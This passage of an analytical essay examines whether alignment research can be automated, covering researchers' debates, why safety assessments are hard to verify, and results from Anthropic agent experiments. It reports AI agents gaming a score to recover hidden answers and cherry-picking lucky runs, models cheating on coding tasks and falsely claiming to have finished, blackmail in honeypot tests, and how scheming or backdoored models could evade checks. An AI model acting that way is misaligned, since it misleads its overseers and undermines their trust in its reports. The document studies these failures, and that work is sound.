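Leike, Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt mostly answer different questions. Leike's categories are about tasks, and Carlsmith's are about judging. Cotton-Barratt's depend partly on abilities and partly on whether anyone can verify progress.

The most important disagreement in the table is over whether choosing a measure counts as conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt says it does, because AI systems could plausibly take over all the rest of empirical research without it, but accepts that in practice it is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part of them. On Carlsmith's definition, the answer varies from case to case. The audit in the blackmail project showed that a good honeypot score could be misleading, so an experiment could test the honeypots, but no experiment available today can show whether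 the audit would give the right answer about a much more capable model that nobody has built.

David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, from earlier in 2026, separates four kinds of work: well-specified technical work, open-ended technical work, formalization and strategic judgment. This division fits Cotton-Barratt's placement. Formalization means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, a researcher might define deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to be aligned, precisely enough to write a test and be confident it tested the right thing. Africa considers formalization the main bottleneck for most of the research programs on the team's list, and reports that three out of five have, by their own account, not found the right precise questions.

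### The case for one skill

Alignment researchers spend most of their working day on tasks that capabilities researchers also do. They write code, start training runs, work out why a run failed and read what the model produced. Leike's estimate that little time goes to decisions that require taste supports this.

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it called aligning superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem". The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so OpenAI had a reason to make the work sound familiar. OpenAI also left what it called sociotechnical problems to experts from other disciplines. Still, recruiting people who had never worked on alignment would make little sense if the work required abilities that machine learning researchers usually lack.

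Cotton-Barratt likewise argues that automating empirical alignment research takes nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so it will probably happen without special effort. Cotton-Barratt therefore does not think speeding it up should be a priority, and would rather people prepare better measures for the automated researchers to use.

The overlap extends beyond routine work. Carlsmith describes capabilities research as requiring creativity, research taste and skill at interpreting data, not just trial and error, and empirical alignment research needs all of these too. Even scalable oversight, a main topic in alignment, matters to capabilities researchers, because if a company wants AI systems to do work its staff cannot easily judge, it has to find some way to train them. Carlsmith therefore expects commercial pressure to remove some of the obstacles to automated alignment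 research.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. The research agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* ran on a general-purpose model. In some runs, the agents started from an idea by a researcher with experience in AI safety, and in others they chose their own direction. The researchers' ideas did not improve the results. However, every agent could consult a survey of earlier research before it began, so they all had access to specialist knowledge.

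### What is left over

Someone still has to choose what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the behavior they care about.

In the study of research agents, human researchers defined deception as stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false. The definition is sensible, but a model that never did this could still mislead users with carefully selected true statements. The researchers also gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each kind of failure. When agents optimized for only one, the improvement did not generalize. The usefulness of the agents' work therefore depended on people deciding beforehand to use several benchmarks.

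People also can't make all of these choices at the start and leave the rest to a machine. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system looks for ways to make another misbehave. Even in this seemingly well-defined job, the system has to decide which kinds of behavior to look for, what situations to create, and whether an ambiguous response counts as misbehavior. Those small decisions affect what the final result means.

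Researchers also have to decide what they are trying to achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are trying to align and what properties it should have. Under one concept it describes, an AI system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. A model that helps a user commit fraud is doing well by that definition, but Lynch and colleagues counted the same behavior as a failure. Engineering skill would not settle which definition is right, and a research agent that optimized for one could make a model worse by the other.

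Finally, some alignment research concerns systems that do not exist yet. Before a developer trains a much more capable model, someone should work out how it might go wrong and what evidence would be enough to show that it isn't scheming. Africa adds the problem of specifying what it would mean for one model to align its successor, in enough detail to write the procedure down. Capabilities researchers also make predictions about future models, but they can test them by building the models. Carlsmith notes that they can usually try again if they are wrong, whereas a developer that wrongly concludes a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance.

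All of this is good evidence that alignment research includes some different tasks and that people have to judge some of its results differently, but it is weaker evidence that the work takes different abilities. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the best models were already decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and suggested that conceptual research might even be easier to automate because nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish. Africa was more doubtful, and in March 2026 expected AI to roughly double the speed of formalization at most over the next 18 months, mainly by suggesting ideas for people to evaluate. Neither forecast rests on much data. Carlsmith was describing an impression, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin and asks whether anyone knows of a good benchmark.

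The people who use the system may need special skills even if the system doesn't. Leike told AXRP about preliminary experiments in which people who couldn't program tried to find mistakes in code with an AI assistant, but didn't know what to ask it. The client that Wentworth describes in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* would have the same trouble with alignment.

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. It argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building up institutions. On this view, even a system with every relevant ability might produce little useful research in an organization that wasn't prepared for it.

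### The dispute over what "conceptual" means

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth objected that all science depends heavily on conceptual thinking, and gave an example from biology. Wentworth wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after releasing them. Some sources said about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Wentworth believes that the lower figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells. The researchers had assumed that it disappears because the cells reabsorb it, but most of it drifts away.

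Wentworth then imagined a scientist who distrusts conceptual thinking and believes only in experiments. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, and most agree on 10 milliseconds, but the 1-millisecond result persists. She concludes that biology is messy and that results sometimes depend on the method. She never considers that one of the experiments might have measured something else.

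Wentworth's earlier post *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* argues that this kind of mistake is normal. At a startup where Wentworth worked, the staff tested changes to the sign-up screens and thought they were learning which content users cared about. It later turned out that the servers were sometimes very slow and that users left while they waited. Some of the most successful changes had worked only because they hid the delay. Wentworth recommends measuring many things at once, since one of them may reveal what is going on. He suspects that some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research contain similar mistakes, but doesn't claim to know which ones.

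Carlsmith replied that ordinary science does take a lot of conceptual thinking, but that the essay defines "conceptual research" by how people can check a result, however much thought it took to produce. Carlsmith gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, an enormous conceptual breakthrough that does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Similarly, once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can design an experiment to find out.

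Wentworth was not satisfied, because people can only check the ideas that an AI system gives them. A researcher who asks whether a paper is missing an important idea can usually tell whether an idea the system names is right, but has no such way to check an answer that the paper looks good. Training a system to produce ideas that people can verify would therefore not show that it had stopped overlooking others.

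Carlsmith answered that capabilities research has this problem as well. A company that asks an AI system for a better neural network design can test whatever the system suggests, but cannot know what it failed to think of. Carlsmith was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other sciences, and this didn't seem to be one. Wentworth roughly agreed, and said that if current training methods fail to make AI systems good at conceptual thinking, those methods will not make them very good at ordinary science either.

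Another commenter thought the essay should have dropped its three categories and only distinguished progress that is easy to verify from progress that is hard to verify. Carlsmith accepted that this distinction is what ultimately matters, but wanted to explain what makes some progress easier to verify. He considered experiments and formal methods two of the most important factors.

Wentworth and Carlsmith disagree less than they appear to, because Wentworth is talking about abilities and Carlsmith about judging. Wentworth's argument supports the view that alignment research is not a separate skill. If all good science requires researchers to ask whether they are measuring the right thing, then a system that is good at capabilities research must be able to ask this too. But the argument also makes it harder to believe that AI systems will become excellent at alignment experiments before they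 learn to think conceptually, because a system that cannot think conceptually will misunderstand some of the experiments it runs.

Carlsmith is right that overlooked ideas are a problem in every field, but the consequences differ. A company that overlooks a better network design ends up with a more expensive model, while one that overlooks the reason a safety test doesn't work may release a dangerous model.

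### The blackmail project, step by step

The blackmail project shows how much of a real alignment study a very good capabilities researcher, human or AI, could do without special preparation.

| Step | Different abilities? | Different task? | Different way of judging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decide that blackmail in a fictional dilemma matters** | Unclear | Yes | Yes, since the real disasters it might predict have not happened |
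| **Suggest explanations for it** | No | No | No, since experiments can test them |
| **Write the honeypots** | No | Yes | Partly, since a realistic scenario may still be a bad test |
| **Choose a second measure to hold back** | Unclear | No | Yes, since the second measure is also a stand-in |
| **Train models and compare their scores** | No | No | No |
| **Explain why the two measures disagree** | No | No | Partly, since a remedy that works is only indirect evidence |
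| **Choose training material for future models** | Unclear | Partly | Yes, since it has to work in situations nobody has tested |

Training on enough honeypot transcripts did lower the score, so a capabilities researcher who joined after the team had written the honeypots and was told only to lower the score would probably have done well. Once the score fell, someone who looked only at it would have had no reason to continue.

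But good capabilities researchers also hold back some test questions, to check that a model has learned the subject instead of the answers. It is harder to decide how different those questions should be from the training material. If the researcher had held back a few dozen of the honeypot-like scenarios used for training, the model would probably have passed those too, and the fix would have looked sound. The audit in the real project was much broader, because Kutasov and colleagues were worried about more than blackmail. So researchers in both fields hold back tests, but choosing this one required a view about what the project was for.

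The capabilities researcher could also have helped explain the blackmail. A team that wants to know why a model is bad at geometry might consider whether some stage of training taught it the wrong method or whether the training data never covered geometry. Kutasov and colleagues considered much the same possibilities for the blackmail and tested them the same way, by changing the training and seeing what happened.

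The decision at the end is an example of what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work, because Anthropic had to choose what to train its next models on. An automated researcher could check far more of that material than people can. Cotton-Barratt also imagines an AI system that is already fairly well aligned, and wants to be more so, helping to decide how training should change it. This would use everything the system understands about itself, but the developer would have to be confident that the system was aligned enough to begin with, however capable it was.

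Bowkis and colleagues expect people and AI systems to divide these steps differently over time. Early in automation, people set the goals and decide what the evidence shows, while AI systems build test scenarios and improve scores, which is roughly how the blackmail project worked. Later, AI systems would invent the measures and propose new lines of research, and people would act more like a funding agency, reading the results and deciding what to support. An AI system might then suggest both the honeypots and the audit, and the people reading its report would have to decide whether those were the right things to measure.

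## Why alignment work is hard to check

Leike distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or debugging the code that ran the honeypots, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether somebody has met them. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about how well somebody did it. Examples include deciding whether the honeypots were worth running and what a paper's results imply.

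Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down exact rules for recognizing one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgment of the result is systematically flawed. Their example is the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves traveled through, despite having no good evidence for it. Asking more physicists would not have corrected the error, because they would have given the same answer.

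The blackmail project included all of these kinds of task. Calculating the rate of misbehavior was a crisp task. Writing a believable office email was a fuzzy one, but anyone who has worked in an office could judge the result. Deciding what a low rate of blackmail implies about a much more capable model is hard to supervise.

### Direct tests and stand-ins

Capabilities researchers have fuzzy tasks too. They may disagree about whether a new neural network design is promising, but they can settle the argument by training a model and looking at its benchmark scores. Charlie Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a similar example from business in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). It is hard to say what makes a good document about company culture, but a company can measure the document's effect on profits.

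Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test of whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but much less informative. A developer that wants an AI system to make money can move between these extremes in steps, scoring the system on a pretend trading account, then on a real one, and eventually on the value of a whole company. The risk increases at each step, but even at the last one a reckless developer could probably fail a few times and learn from it.

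Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect tests because the most direct test of a superintelligence would be to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. A benchmark is also an indirect test of how useful a model will be, but the developer can release the model and see how accurate the benchmark was. Griffin leaves open whether alignment researchers can find a test that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, and thinks the prospects for automating alignment research depend heavily on the answer.

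### How honest research could give a false result

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about alignment research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would at least know that it had failed.

For each new model, alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is scheming. The assessment could be a long technical report or one person's judgment. To release the model safely, the developer needs the estimated risk to be low and the estimate to be calibrated. If a developer's estimates are calibrated, about one in every hundred models that it gives a 1% risk of scheming will be scheming.

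Such an assessment depends on at least two judgments that are hard to supervise: how much each stand-in shows about scheming, and how to combine many studies whose errors may be related. The studies may rely on the same method or theory, and their reviewers may share a bias. The assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if each study is right about its own uncertainty.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people would find it harder to spot them in AI research:

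- **Training for approval:** Training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** AI systems make errors that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- **Shared errors:** Copies of a model tend to go wrong together.
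- **Volume:** An assessment may draw on far more studies than people could have produced, which makes it harder to see how they depend on each other.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding:** A way to align superintelligence may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

There is already some evidence for the effect of training for approval. In RLHF experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted more of the model's wrong answers after the training than before. Ryan Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They say many errors of this kind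 are still relatively easy to catch. The point about arguments beyond human understanding is more speculative because it concerns research that does not exist yet.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors. Physicists abandoned the ether, for example, after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, it might come too late, after the developer has released a misaligned model.

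Developers do learn from the models they release. Anthropic's models blackmailed people in tests, and the company found a remedy before any of them caused a disaster this way. This is consistent with the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which concerns models capable of irreversible damage. The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn about such models from earlier ones. The lessons are more likely to carry over if each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

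### Ten studies with one assumption in common

An example shows how much it matters whether the errors in different studies are related. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It commissions ten studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a scheming model and no chance of flagging one that isn't scheming. All ten find no scheming.

If each of the ten studies has a 10% chance of missing a scheming model, and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten would miss it is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion.

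Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every study misses the scheming. If it is right, each study has about a 5.3% chance of missing it for some reason of its own, so its total error rate is still 10%. The probability that all ten miss a scheming model is now:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^10 ≈ 0.05

This is about 500 million times higher than before, although no individual study has become less accurate. The table shows the developer's remaining risk in each case, calculated with Bayes' rule.

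| Studies that clear the model | Chance that they would all miss a scheming model | Remaining chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 10% | 2.4% |
| **Ten independent studies** | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| **Ten that share the theory** | 5% | 1.2% |
| **A hundred that share the theory** | 5% | 1.2% |
| **Ten that share the theory and one that does not** | 0.5% | 0.12% |

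After the first study, the next nine only halve the risk, and another ninety barely reduce it further. A single study that doesn't depend on the theory reduces the risk tenfold. An automated researcher could easily produce the other ninety, but nobody will think to ask for a different kind of study until someone notices that the studies all depend on the same theory.

Real studies do not list all their assumptions. The relationship between their errors can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that assumed this would not happen might then fail at the same time. A developer could try to avoid the problem by having an AI system select a few key papers, but would then have to trust the system's judgment about which papers matter.

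Researchers can measure how often AI systems make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two chatbot responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

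More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more likely to coincide. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one set of questions, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

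Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to get a second opinion from another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. Among the most capable judges, however, Hossain and colleagues found that having the same developer made almost no difference. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones roughly doubled the independent information, but the three strongest models alone still gave the most accurate majority vote. Judging chatbot responses is much easier than judging alignment research, so these figures may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that agreement between AI reviewers is independent confirmation.

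### Is research easier to evaluate than to produce?

OpenAI based its 2022 plan partly on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. If that is true, people can let AI systems do the research and still control its quality. Leike defended this belief at length later that year in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

One of Leike's arguments comes from computer science. For a large class of problems, called NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even though finding one may take an enormous search. Similarly, a sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Leike also points out that people can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and that companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working.

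The closest comparison to alignment research is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes its authors more than 1,000 hours and its reviewers about 12. Even so, separate committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. That is only 14.5 percentage points above the 62.5% expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, and committees that agree can still both be wrong.

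Trials with known errors are a better test, and reviewers do poorly in them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors. Short training courses helped only a little.

Leike accepted that the principle has exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Research that an AI system has designed to deceive people may also be much harder to judge. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will miss it. Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is when people cannot try things out, as when they have to review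 a program without running it. Alignment researchers face much the same problem when they assess a model that may be too dangerous to release.

Another exception comes from Wentworth's objection, since people can check a flaw that an AI system points out but not a report that nothing is missing. The comparison with NP problems has the same limit. Someone can prove that a puzzle has a solution by showing it, but for large puzzles there is no known general way to give a short proof that no solution exists. Claiming that a safety assessment has overlooked nothing is more like claiming that a puzzle has no solution.

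Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found some evidence that AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best AI system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported all their measures and all the data they had excluded. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems raised this.

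Seven errors are too few to support a firm conclusion, and newer models may do better. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. The most successful system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct. A reviewer that flags everything will find most of the errors, but people then have to do much of the evaluation themselves.

Leike also argued that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, people have a problem even without AI, because anyone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. This is true, but people can also judge a colleague's work by how it was produced, which may be harder with an AI system. In an example based on Carlsmith's, a reader who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook can still find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

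Records of how an AI system did its work can replace some of that evidence. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-generated research for hidden flaws in method. Auditing from the finished paper alone was 53.7% accurate on a balanced set, where guessing would be about 50% accurate. With records of the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The principle therefore holds up better if evaluators can see how the system reached its results, but they then have much more to read.

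### Leike's replies

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike acknowledges that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task but doubts that this has to prevent automation. His main reason is that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several parts of the field. They can use automated auditing to measure how well a released model behaves. They can test control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned, by having AI systems attack the safeguards and counting how often the attacks succeed.

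Another measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Leike lists for scalable oversight and for research on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Suppose a weak model gets 60% of a set of questions right. A strong model gets 80% if it trains on the correct answers, and 75% if it trains on the weak model's answers using some new method. The new method has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the weak model and the fully trained strong one:

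PGR = (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75

The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Because PGR is a single number, research agents can work on improving it without human help, and in some experiments they have. But researchers can calculate it only when they have the correct answers, and nobody has them in the situation PGR is meant to represent. Deciding how much a high PGR shows about that situation is still a fuzzy task.

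Where there is no such measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, having AI systems optimize for it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat. But people can fix only the weaknesses they notice, and the systems will have a strong incentive to exploit the rest.

Leike would also have models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition helps rule out luck and careless mistakes, but it does not help when an experiment measures the wrong thing. In Wentworth's nerve cell example, biologists could repeat the misleading measurement a thousand times and get 1 millisecond every time.

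His remaining suggestion is to let models try many things and keep the best results. How well this works depends on who selects them. Suppose one attempt in 100 leads to a real discovery, and five in 100 contain an error that reviewers mistake for a discovery. Five of every six results the reviewers keep will then be wrong. Running a million attempts instead of a thousand produces more discoveries, but the proportion of wrong results stays the same. The developer would have to improve its reviewers to lower it.

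These methods could still make alignment research much faster, as Leike argues, because so much of it is engineering. They are less useful for the remaining fuzzy tasks. Leike says his team doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Its best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the tasks for which it had reliable answers, so its techniques had little to improve.

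### Generalization and scalable oversight

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers will have to train AI systems to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. They consider two ways to train them for this.

One approach is to train a system on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer might want a system that can design an experiment to show whether a model is honest. The developer could train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. The system might learn a lot about what makes models lie, but if the existing tests do not measure honesty, it will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer also cannot check directly whether the skill has carried over, because nobody can grade the harder task.

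AI systems already write good essays, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that skill at fuzzy tasks develops without much special effort. In their view, people judge ordinary writing reliably, so developers can train models on it directly.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about generalization. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a system on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third. An automated researcher could run a huge number of such experiments and look for patterns in when skills carry over. Carlsmith notes that the method fails if the system is scheming, because it could behave well on the levels people can grade and badly on the one they can't.

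The other approach is scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if people could judge every part of a research question, the parts might be hard to combine. In debate, the parts usually form a logical argument, so people can reject a conclusion by finding one step that fails. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and combining them requires knowing how their errors are related. In the example of the ten studies, a person could check each one, correctly give it a 10% chance of error, and still wrongly conclude that the overall risk was one in 40 billion.

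No existing method handles this well, according to Bowkis and colleagues. They suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting and from safety engineering, where people sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a network would help with known connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but not with connections nobody has noticed.

### What this means for the definition

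Success on crisp tasks alone cannot show that a developer has built an automated alignment researcher. A system might write flawless code, reproduce any published experiment and raise any score people ask it to. It could do most of the field's work, measured by hours, and might even meet Leike's 99% standard. None of this would show whether it could tell a good safety test from a bad one, or notice that ten reassuring studies depended on the same theory. Carlsmith's standard requires it to do both as well as top experts.

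A human-level system would not have to get such judgments right every time, since people don't either. But to find out whether it is as good as people, someone has to grade both. If the graders share the human researchers' blind spots, they may mark the system down when it is right and the researchers are wrong. They may also prefer a system that has learned to tell them what they expect to hear.

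Researchers have proposed partial ways around this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, and testing whether AI assistance helps non-specialists reach the right answer. They also suggest giving a system the notes and code from a research project completed after its training data ends, and comparing its decisions with what the researchers eventually learned. Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether people can find them with an AI system's help.

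Tests like these would be much better evidence than a perfect score in coding. But they can only use questions with known answers, and an automated alignment researcher would have to work on many open questions.

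## What AI research agents have done in alignment experiments

In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine research agents spent five days trying to raise performance gap recovered (PGR). That August, Anthropic published a larger study in which agents trained models to stop deceiving, flattering and otherwise misbehaving. Agents outscored human researchers in both studies but have done less well in experiments that relied more on interpretation and judgment.

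### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The nine agents had to find ways to train a strong model, the student, using only the answers of a weaker one, the teacher. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach by training on the correct answers that the student closes. The human researchers in the study achieved a PGR of 0.23 and the agents 0.97. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% by training on the correct answers, a PGR of 0.23 brings the student to 64.6% and 0.97 brings it to 79.4%.

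Both models were small: the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for a combined 800 hours. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

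Each agent had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. They also did worse when given a fixed workflow. Without one, they tended to test an idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

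Most of the resulting methods were easy to understand. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Wen and colleagues say they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to think of them.

The comparison with humans favors the agents. The two people worked for seven days, or 112 hours in total at eight hours a day, and they tuned existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were practicing on the test that produced their final score.

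Some agents exploited the PGR score to work out correct answers that the team had hidden from them, changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it. On math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding questions, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program to find out.

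The team had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but predicted none of these tricks. Capping submissions at about ten in hundreds of hours stopped the tricks, but looser caps did not. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

The researchers then took two methods that agents had found on the chat task and tried them on math and coding. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on coding. This method relied on the student making good guesses without training, and the student's guesses were much worse for code.

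The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. One of the agents' methods improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of random variation. Anthropic's shorter account describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the trial shows little about how the best method would have done. They suspect that their method for finding out what Sonnet 4 already knew was too crude. They also found that agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

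Anthropic calls these agents "Automated Alignment Researchers", but says their success does not mean that frontier models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It chose this problem because success on it has a single, objective measure, which most alignment problems lack.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study covered problems much closer to ordinary safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and later revised it under the title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Five agents at a time, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one type of misbehavior in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent repeated the same loop:

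1. It read a survey of earlier research, which four other agents had compiled, and a leaderboard of everything the team of agents had tried so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a more capable model. Another check made sure that the code matched the paper.
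4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end AI chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and added the result to the leaderboard.

The loop ran until the scores stopped improving, with a limit of 48 hours. For most failures, the agents tried between 150 and 220 methods.

The score resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect result. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is:

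(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

A model that was truthful 40% of the time before training and 85% afterward has closed 45 of the 60 points between its baseline and a perfect score, or 75% of the gap. The agents optimized the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks (the nth root of the product of n shares). If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on just the easiest one.

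| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Agents' time to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | Exploits a loophole instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Immediate, as every human idea scored zero |
| **Deception** | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 hours |
| **Prompt injection** | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2.8 hours |
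| **Jailbreaks** | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 hours |
| **Social bias** | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 hours, though every human idea scored zero |
| **Privacy violation** | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
| **Power seeking** | Does harm or acts covertly to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% | 3.5 hours, though the human idea failed the capability check |
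| **Hallucination** | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| **Concealing uncertainty** | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No human ideas |
| **Sycophancy** | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 hours |

For each failure, the team also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard improved the model's score on this hidden test for all ten failures. Some of the hidden tests were harder to pass by luck than others. The one for prompt injection put the model in a new setting where it had to use software tools. The one for power seeking used other games from a benchmark the agents had already optimized for.

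The strongest evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditing tool that the researchers had not used to choose between methods. In its audits, models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, groups of 12 agents each spent a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures simultaneously.

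### What the fixes cost

The researchers had to check that the fixes didn't make the models useless, since a model that refuses every request will never help with a harmful one. They tested the models' general knowledge, math and ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the plausible range for the new model's score on any test was entirely below the original model's range.

This check could miss a substantial loss. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that a model could still pass after its score fell by up to about 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the winning method made the model worse at following instructions, and in five cases the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the math score by 10 points. Each drop alone might have been random variation, but it is hard to explain a decline in instruction following in all ten cases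 that way, even though some of the failures shared a model and therefore a baseline score.

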